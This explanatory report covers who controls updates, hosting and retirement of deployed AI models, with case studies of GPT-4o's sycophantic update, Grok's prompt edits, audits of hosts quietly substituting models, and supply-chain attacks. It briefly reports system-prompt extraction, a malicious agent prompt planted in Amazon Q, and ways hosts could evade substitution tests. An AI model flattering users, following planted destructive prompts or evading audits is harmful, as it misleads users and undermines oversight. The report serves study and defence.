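# Who controls the updating, hosting and retirement of deployed AI models, and what power that gives them

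## What is there to control once an AI model is deployed?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Companies, public agencies and private people now use general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to draft letters, write software and read case files. A developer deploys a model by making it available for real work. After that, the supplier fixes faults, adds restrictions, trains new versions and eventually withdraws the model, often within two years of launch. Because customers have built their own procedures around the model, whoever makes these decisions can change or stop work that others depend on. Makers of phones, cars and tractors have had similar control over their products since those products began to run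 on software.

### The parts of a deployed system

The main thing to control is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. That spending produces a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

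Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. In the assessment's own example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. When a customer makes a request, their software sends text over the network to the supplier's servers, along with a version name that identifies the model it wants. A router may then pick one of several models. The supplier, or the business that built the application, adds a system prompt before the text, with standing instructions about tone, subject and limits. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller model, screens the request and often the answer too, and blocks or redirects whatever it rates as risky. The main model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, a sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.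 Along the way, the model may use tools such as web search or the customer's own database. The order of these steps differs somewhat between suppliers.

Each part can be changed separately. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists version names, routing, retirements, safety filters and tool policies among the things that shape a model's behaviour and lie outside the user's direct control. The philosopher Lange (2026) notes in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the parts can run in different locations and come from different firms.

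Some version names identify one fixed set of weights, while others are aliases that the supplier can point at a new model whenever it likes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names at every release, with two weeks' notice by email, and advises most customers to name a specific stable model in working applications. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that, from the Claude 4.6 generation onward, even a short name without a date refers to a single fixed model, and any updated model gets a new name.

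### Patching, retraining, hosting and retirement

Patching here means changing the system around the weights, such as a line in the system prompt, a classifier's threshold or a routing rule. It can take only hours. Retraining means producing new weights and putting them into service. Developers seldom repeat the whole of training; they usually train an existing model further on selected data, which is called fine-tuning and costs much less. Hosting means running the model, including deciding where it runs, who gets an account and how much each customer may use it. Retirement means ending service, and it normally begins with deprecation, the notice that a version will end. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*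 promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

Customers have two partial defences against unwanted changes. The first is version pinning, which means staying on one fixed version by naming it specifically instead of using an alias that can switch to a newer one. Pinning keeps the weights fixed, but Anthropic warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling step can still change, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour under the same model name, which a customer may find hard to detect. A pin also lasts only as long as someone serves the version. The second defence, rollback, means returning to an earlier version after a change, and it has the same limit. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud, lets customers switch back to the previous major version only until that version retires.

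### Three arrangements

Control over the four activities depends mostly on whose computers run the model and who holds the weights. Customers use a hosted model over a network and never have its weights. Two companies can still share the decisions about a hosted model. For example, Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service or to the version Google manages, because those platforms set their own.

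A supplier can also install a closed model inside the customer's network. Google offers Gemini this way, on dedicated hardware that it manages and connects to the customer's local network. The trade outlet SiliconANGLE (2025) described the platform's updates as "zero-touch", meaning they need no work from the customer's staff. For sites with no outside connection, Google has customers download the platform's software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and verify it with a checksum, a short code used to detect changes to the file. Customers at these sites choose when to bring in an update, though the supplier still decides what it contains.

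Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, keep a copy indefinitely and train it further. However, *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper in favour of fully open models, points out that the original developer may stop publishing new official versions or change the licence.

| Activity | Hosted model | Closed model in the customer's network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
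| Patching | Supplier decides, at any time | Supplier writes the patch; a customer without an outside connection decides when it enters | Whoever runs the copy decides |
| Retraining | Supplier decides; customer chooses among the versions on offer | Supplier decides what to train; the contract and the connection settle when it arrives | Developer decides on new official versions; anyone can train their own copy |
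| Hosting | Supplier or cloud company | Customer provides the site; supplier may manage the machines | Customer, or a cloud company the customer picks |
| Retirement | Supplier or cloud company sets the date | Depends on the licence and on any technical lock | Nobody can recall existing copies |

The last column applies only to people who run the copy themselves. According to its documentation, Microsoft retired its hosted versions of two of Meta's Llama 3 models in favour of a later one. Customers who rented those models from Microsoft had to move, as they would with any other retired model, even though Meta publishes the weights.

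### The power to change or stop

In this report, power means the ability to change or stop a system that another party relies on, without that party's consent. Consent means agreement to the specific change. Nearly every customer has accepted terms of service that permit updates in general, and if that counted as consent to each update, hardly any supplier would have power over its customers. The term is not meant as a criticism, since it also covers a lot of ordinary, welcome maintenance.

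The definition borrows from Lange, who describes a provider's control over an AI companion as the combined ability to determine how the system responds, alter it unilaterally, and end it. Lange's moral objection is narrower. It concerns products that invite the trust of a personal relationship while a company outside the relationship can rewrite the companion. An insurer or a hospital has no such relationship with its software, so the objection mostly does not apply, but the provider can still alter or end that software.

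How much this power matters depends on the customer's position. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, argues that the danger is greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get them reviewed. An agency that has rebuilt its procedures around one model may meet all four conditions, while a hobbyist who can switch to a rival in an afternoon is barely subject to the provider's power.

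A supplier exercises control over a deployed model when it ships a change or closes an account. It can also threaten to do so, for example in a dispute over price, and a threat that works leaves no technical trace because the system carries on as before. Somebody else can also order the supplier to act, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. A supplier's good intentions give some protection against its own misuse of this control, but much less against orders from anyone who can compel it to act.

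### A benefits office over eighteen months

A hypothetical county benefits office rents a hosted model through a cloud company, on Microsoft's published terms, to summarise disability claims and draft letters to claimants.

In the third month, the supplier learns that people have been coaxing overdose instructions out of the model, and it tightens a safety classifier. Disability files are full of medication lists and past suicide attempts, so the office now gets refusals instead of some summaries. The supplier made this decision alone and told no customers. Pinning the model version did not prevent the change, because the version name and weights stayed the same. Microsoft promises that runtime patches for security vulnerabilities will not affect a production model's outputs, but a stricter classifier is meant to affect them.

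Some months later a retrained version appears. It writes clearer letters and is stricter about missing payslips, so it marks more claims as incomplete. The developer chose what to train for, and the cloud company chooses when the new version becomes the default, giving customers at least two weeks' notice. The office can switch as soon as the default changes, wait until its current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. Microsoft offers the same three settings in its government clouds, where an office like this might well have to buy. But those clouds usually run only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives, so keeping an old version there may delay the change by only a month. The notice goes to whoever manages the cloud account. Caseworkers may hear about it from a colleague, but claimants, whose payments depend on the result, do not hear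 about it.

Finally, Microsoft retires the model. It sets the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, closes the model to new customers after 12 months, and emails the account's owners at least 60 days before the end. It grants no extensions, and it reserves the right to retire a model early, with shorter notice, over a security or compliance problem. After retirement, all the office's requests fail if it opted out of upgrades. Otherwise, they go to a different model. Customers experienced such a switch on 31 March 2026, when Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, in eight regions where GPT-5.1 had not previously been available as a standard deployment. Over the whole period, the office could delay some changes and test for others, but it could not refuse any of them permanently.

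### One channel for repairs and impositions

The change that caused the office's trouble with the classifier may have saved lives elsewhere. A deployed system's update channel is the combined technical and legal route by which changes reach it, and repairs and unwelcome changes go through it in the same way.

There is a strong case for developers keeping access to their models after deployment. A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit or revoke access, improve the safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release of the most capable systems, notes that the developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that hosts of closed models "can universally roll out fixes", whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot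 guarantee that anyone will adopt one. The remaining control is over distribution, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the platforms that distribute models as the natural place for access controls. A platform can take down a dangerous model, which deters casual users but does little about people who have already saved a copy.

Lange recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, and overnight ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse harmful ideas. Within days the company used the same update channel to roll the change back for everyone. If people had been running their own copies, many would have escaped the bad update, but any who had installed it might have kept it for months.

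The parties often disagree about which kind of change has been made. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika. Many users said their companion had become a cold stranger and treated the change as a betrayal, though a parent or a regulator could reasonably have called it a correction. A rule requiring each user's agreement before any change would have spared those users. But in the benefits example, the same rule would have left the overdose instructions unfixed for every customer who refused the patch or never answered the email.

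## How do updates change a model's behaviour, and can users tell?

A supplier can change a deployed model's behaviour by training it further, replacing its weights while keeping its name, editing the system prompt, tightening a safety classifier or sending requests to another model. Users see only the answers. Answers to identical requests vary even without an update, so users can mistake an update for random variation, or the reverse. The two are hardest to tell apart after a silent update, which the supplier does not tell users about.

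### The routes of change

Developers often release further-trained weights under an existing model name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. For each update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, such as correctness and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A change in the mix of signals can therefore affect conversations on any subject. Training on one kind of text can also change how a model handles others. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained one of Meta's Llama models on programming examples and could detect the effect in how it continued Wikipedia passages.

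A host can also alter the weights without training. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, which saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers, and the model usually keeps the same name.

Editing the system prompt requires no training, and the new text applies to every conversation that uses it. Tightening a safety classifier does not affect most requests, and an outsider can hardly tell a stricter classifier from a retrained model that refuses more often. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but they had no way to check.

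Rerouting can be deliberate or accidental. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one twice the size, and recorded this in its public changelog. At Anthropic the rerouting was accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's answers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The bugs still went undetected for weeks.

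### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

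Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. However, its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The company overruled the testers and didn't announce the change because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

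By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Users could easily see that something had changed, but finding the cause from outside was harder. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt and had compared it with the prompt after the rollback. He thought the differences might have caused the flattery. OpenAI blamed the training instead. The company had also edited the prompt during the emergency, so some of the differences may have come from that fix.

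### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. X users noticed almost immediately because Grok's replies were public. xAI explained the incident within two days.

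Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the May edit also explained Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll.

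The published prompts only partly helped outsiders understand Grok's behaviour in July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone could read it, and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) described the edit for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed this to a different change, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had accidentally fed Grok old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

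If that account is right, reading the published prompt would not have shown everything the model received, because other code could add text to the prompt first. Outsiders could see the offensive posts and one suspicious edit, but had to rely on xAI for the rest of the explanation. That month, a group of lawmakers asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

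### Update opacity

Flattery and praise of Hitler are easy to notice, but a more typical update changes a model's output in some borderline cases. Even expert users may be unable to say why the new version gives a different output for the same input, a problem the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls update opacity. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) trace it to several causes in *Update Opacity*. The supplier may have kept no usable record of the change, users may be unable to get the record in time, or it may be too technical for them.

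In their hypothetical example, doctors use an AI system to decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep them under observation. Over eight months they learn when to trust it. Then hospitals upgrade their scanners' software, and the supplier retrains the model to suit the new images. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Suppose a junior doctor unaware of this leaves a patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew enough about the change.

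Telling everyone about every update would not solve this, because doctors in an emergency would ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Before launch, the supplier lists the properties that matter, such as accuracy, robustness and how well human oversight works, and decides how to measure each one. At every update it takes the measurements again. A serious deterioration moves the system to a lower level of trustworthiness, which calls for a response such as reassessment or rollback. For smaller changes, the supplier discloses the update if

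Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, and Δ is a distance between the two lists, such as the sum of absolute differences. The threshold ε depends on the setting. Frontline staff would get a short banner in the tool they already use, and auditors would get a full record.

Comparing each version with the one first deployed is sensible. Suppose the threshold is five points and ten successive updates each move the same measurement by one point in the same direction. The sixth update would trigger a notice, but if each version were compared only with the previous one, none of the updates would.

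The scheme's weak point is its list of measurements. If the stroke system's supplier measures only overall accuracy and calibration, the distance stays small and doctors are not told about the update. To detect a change in something like the transfer rate for patients over 75, the supplier must have thought to measure it beforehand. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a threshold applied to the measurements it did have might well have missed the problem. The supplier also calculates the distance and picks the threshold itself. Ferrario and Hatherley respond that the supplier would bear documented responsibility for deciding that an update was too small to disclose, and that reviewers could examine that decision later. They have not yet tested the scheme in practice.

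### Early attempts to measure change from outside

Chen and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to measure how updates change a model's behaviour. They compared two named versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, so they knew the version had changed. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the original results, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that the model had got much worse.

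The newsletter AI as Normal Technology objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that every number in the test was prime. It tested 500 composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves) and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". On this reading, neither version was checking for factors, and only the default guess had changed. The newsletter distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from initial training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change a lot.

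Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. The revised test doesn't fully answer the objection, although the result looks like a real decline for GPT-4. The critics had left out composites with small factors, whereas the revised test drew its composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so a program that called these composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%.

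Their programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70%. The code had improved, but a customer whose software ran it automatically would have seen most of it fail. The critics acknowledged that the distinction between capability and behaviour therefore matters little to someone who depends on the model.

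Many of a model's answers can also change even when its average score changes little. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some old errors disappeared and new ones appeared. A user who had learned which kinds of question to double-check would have had to relearn them.

Gao and colleagues asked whether a host is really serving the model that it advertises. Their method needs a reference, which for an open-weight model can be a copy run from the published weights. The auditor sends the same 25 or so prompts to the reference and to the host's endpoint, the network address where it serves the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). It then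 calculates

discrepancy = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the discrepancy between them should be close to zero. To learn how large it can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times on answers that all come from the reference. A discrepancy well above that range suggests a different model or different settings. In trials with quantised and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught the change about three times in four.

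In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies serving Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit of a single task cost a dollar or less. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from one of them differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. A faulty setting can have the same effect as a cheaper model, so the result does not prove that anyone was cheating. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

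### Newer tests and their blind spots

A dishonest host could try to defeat such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or that recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those. The fewer requests a host diverts, the harder the substitution is to detect. In the paper's experiments, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantised versions of the smaller Llama models less than 20% of the time, even without mixing, and text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because a host can put a false name in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues see more promise in attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote computer is running, but the host has to agree to provide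 it.

Monitoring can be much cheaper when a host reveals log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly for technical reasons, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the price of GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

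Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is reassuring for customers who pin a version there. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. The published weights of these models never change, but a host can change how it runs them. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier cases, two said they could not share details and two did not reply, so outsiders do not know whether these were new weights or routine changes of hardware and software.

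Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, but the 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost equally likely to come first, and the answer switches between them. A tiny change in the weights is enough to break this near-tie. The method finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later checks whether both words still appear. Over 23 days it detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One of these matched Together AI's January redirect, which gave rare outside confirmation of a detected change.

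Recent work has also examined resellers, which add another company between the customer and the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to models, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of the official service. Passing the test would not have proved a reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

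### What a customer could catch

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether an update has made its summaries worse. Caseworkers check each summary and mark it as a pass or a fail. The old version passes 90% of the time, and the office wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of summaries per version is

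n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% requirements, the next bracket measures how much pass rates vary by chance, and 0.05 is the fall that the office wants to detect, which would affect one claimant in twenty. Caseworkers would have to check about 1,360 summaries, including 680 from before the change. If the office runs both versions on the same files, and 12% of the files switch between pass and fail in either direction, about 375 files are enough. Checking those would still take many days.

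If the update also introduces a serious error that appears once in 10,000 requests, the office has about a 7% chance of seeing it at least once in 680 tries (1 − 0.9999⁶⁸⁰). For a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 summaries, probably more than it produces in a year. If the old version already made the error once in 10,000 requests and the new one makes it twice in 10,000, showing the difference with the same reliability would take roughly 235,000 summaries per version. These figures assume that the error occurs at random. If it appears only after a particular phrase or for a particular kind of user, the office could run any number of ordinary files without seeing it.

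The cheap monitors would not fill this gap. They are good at detecting when a host has altered the weights for everyone, and the office could use one as an alarm to decide when to run the expensive test. But neither a stricter classifier for overdose instructions nor a rule that sends only long documents to a cheaper model would change the reply to the letter "x". To catch changes like these, the office must keep a set of its own difficult files and run them regularly. It will then notice if many of them start failing, though it still won't know which part of the system changed.

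The supplier is much better placed than its customers to notice a change in behaviour. If its model handles ten million requests a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about 1,000 times daily, and the supplier can compare logs from before and after the update. Customers see the same errors, but mostly one at a time and in different organisations, so each error looks like an ordinary mistake unless they have some way to share what they've seen.

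## What do attacks and failures in software updates show?

Software companies were updating their customers' computers over the internet long before anyone deployed a large AI model, and some of those updates went badly wrong. Attackers prize update channels because customers have already agreed to accept updates from the supplier, and many install them automatically. The installer usually runs with administrator rights because it has to replace parts of the system, so code that arrives this way can read or delete almost anything. A single release can also reach every customer within hours, whether it contains malicious code or an honest mistake. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, instead of breaking into thousands of organisations separately.

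### Four failures, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 attackers stole an administrator's credentials for the update server of M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian companies use. Cisco Talos, a security research group that the software's maker let in to investigate, found a file on the server, dated 31 May, that gave the attackers remote control. SecurityWeek reported that they later redirected the server's update traffic to their own machine for several hours, then restored the original settings. A backdoor (a hidden way in) that they had already planted in M.E.Doc then fetched NotPetya, which struck on 27 June. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) concluded that its makers wanted to cause damage and had made recovery very unlikely. According to Cisco, Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000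 companies in Ukraine were affected. NotPetya also hit multinationals with operations there.

The intruders at SolarWinds, which sells the network management program Orion, were more patient. Krebs on Security (2021) recounts that an Orion update in October 2019 already contained their test code, and that by February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor. Their tool, Sunspot, sat on the machine where SolarWinds compiled Orion's source code into a program that computers can run. Sunspot checked every second whether a build had started and, when one had, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes safeguards in the tool that kept builds from failing and alerting the developers. SolarWinds then signed the compromised update and sent it out as usual. It told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers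 might have installed it. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers seem to have chosen only a few hundred of them to receive further malware.

An attacker can also gain control of updates by becoming a trusted maintainer, as happened with XZ Utils, a free compression program found in many versions of Linux. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it, and someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in late 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes Tan arriving with a "supporting cast" of other accounts. Tan gained the other developers' trust and eventually became co-maintainer, with the right to add code directly, according to The Intercept (2024). Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, and Collin confirmed in a statement hosted by Openwall (2024) that Tan had created and signed the release files. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, disclosed the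 backdoor on 29 March 2024. TechTarget reported that he had started investigating because remote logins were slow and used a surprising amount of processing power. The backdoor could have given access to a great many servers, but it did little harm because the bad versions had by then reached mostly test releases of Linux.

CrowdStrike, the company that analysed Sunspot, caused a much larger disruption by accident. Its Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows and monitors for intrusions. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a content update, a routine file to help the sensor gather data on new attack techniques. The update relied on 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's validation missed the mismatch. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows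 computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but a computer that crashes every time it starts can't download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Customers could choose to run an older version of the sensor, but that setting didn't apply to content updates. Similarly, pinning the version of an AI model doesn't stop the supplier from tightening a safety classifier.

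### Attacks on AI tools

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. In July 2025, according to Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2025), someone used an access token to put malicious code into the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reported that the extension had nearly one million installs. The malicious code was meant to wipe data and included a prompt, which is a set of ordinary-language instructions for an AI agent. Amazon had already distributed the code, but a syntax error by the attacker kept it from running.

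The best-documented compromise of an AI component in 2026 was of LiteLLM, a free gateway that passes an organisation's requests to models from many suppliers. Such gateways often hold the organisation's access keys to all of these models. Attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in seven months.

On 24 March the attackers used a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code, to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index where programmers get Python software. The malware collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the index and published its timeline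 later, so its figures probably deserve more weight. PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions, so some victims may have installed LiteLLM through another package without knowing it.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes new versions, and in October an attacker took it over. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that the company accidentally published on 27 May. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an experimental tool and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site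 where the company keeps its code. Through that token, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers. On 21 October the attacker tried to make the pipeline take its code from another repository, failed to get the change approved, and used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the release went out at about 11:40 UTC, an outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Ready-to-run copies on another site stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

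These attacks all hit the ordinary software around models, not the models' weights. A campaign in May 2026 also hit such software, putting malware into the Python library of the French developer Mistral.

### What each defence checks

Code signing is the oldest and most common defence. The supplier computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The customer's computer holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who controls only a download server can't pass this check.

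The two attacks on LiteLLM show what such checks can and cannot detect. In March the attackers bypassed the pipeline. PyPI now offers projects a signed record of how they published each release, so customers can notice one that didn't go through the usual pipeline. In October the attackers' release did go through it, so the record would probably have looked normal. The SolarWinds and XZ backdoors also carried genuine signatures, as would a change that a court ordered the supplier to ship.

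The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, limits the damage when someone steals a key. It gives different keys different jobs. Some approve files, while others confirm that a list of files is current, so that an attacker can't pass off an old version with known flaws as the latest. It also allows threshold signatures, where customers' computers accept a release only if a minimum number of keyholders have signed it. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year and that the thefts are independent. Signing with one key then fails 5% of the time. If a release needs three of five keys, a thief must get at least three, and the chance of that is

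10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms are the chances that thieves get exactly three, four or five keys, and the 10 and the 5 count the possible combinations. The total is about 0.12%, roughly 43 times lower than with one key. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the chance of thieves getting enough keys to about three in ten million. But if each keyholder has a 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day, a supplier that needed all five signatures would be unable to ship an urgent repair on 23% of days, compared with 0.12% if it needed only three.

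The calculation depends heavily on the keys being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single break-in exposes every key, the three-of-five rule fails about 1.1% of the time, nearly ten times as often. At LiteLLM, the attacker used one token to reach both of the engineers' tokens that the release required.

Five secure keys would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. The Sunspot malware changed the source file before compilation, so all five keyholders would have received the same backdoored program and signed it unknowingly. The 0.12% is the chance that thieves can sign without the company, so it doesn't cover this attack, in which the company itself signed the program. More signatures would have helped only if each signer had checked something independently.

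Reproducible builds let several people compile a program on separate computers and compare hashes. Developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. A clean computer would have produced a different hash from SolarWinds' own, and the mismatch would have prompted questions. After the March attack, LiteLLM made a simpler check by comparing its published releases from v1.78.0 to v1.82.6 with the public source code, and found that they matched.

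The method does not help when the malicious code is already in the files that everyone compiles. Anyone who built XZ from Tan's release files got the same backdoored program as everyone else. But Tan had left one part of the backdoor out of the public source repository, so anyone who compared the repository with the release files would have found a difference, though they would still have had to realise that it mattered.

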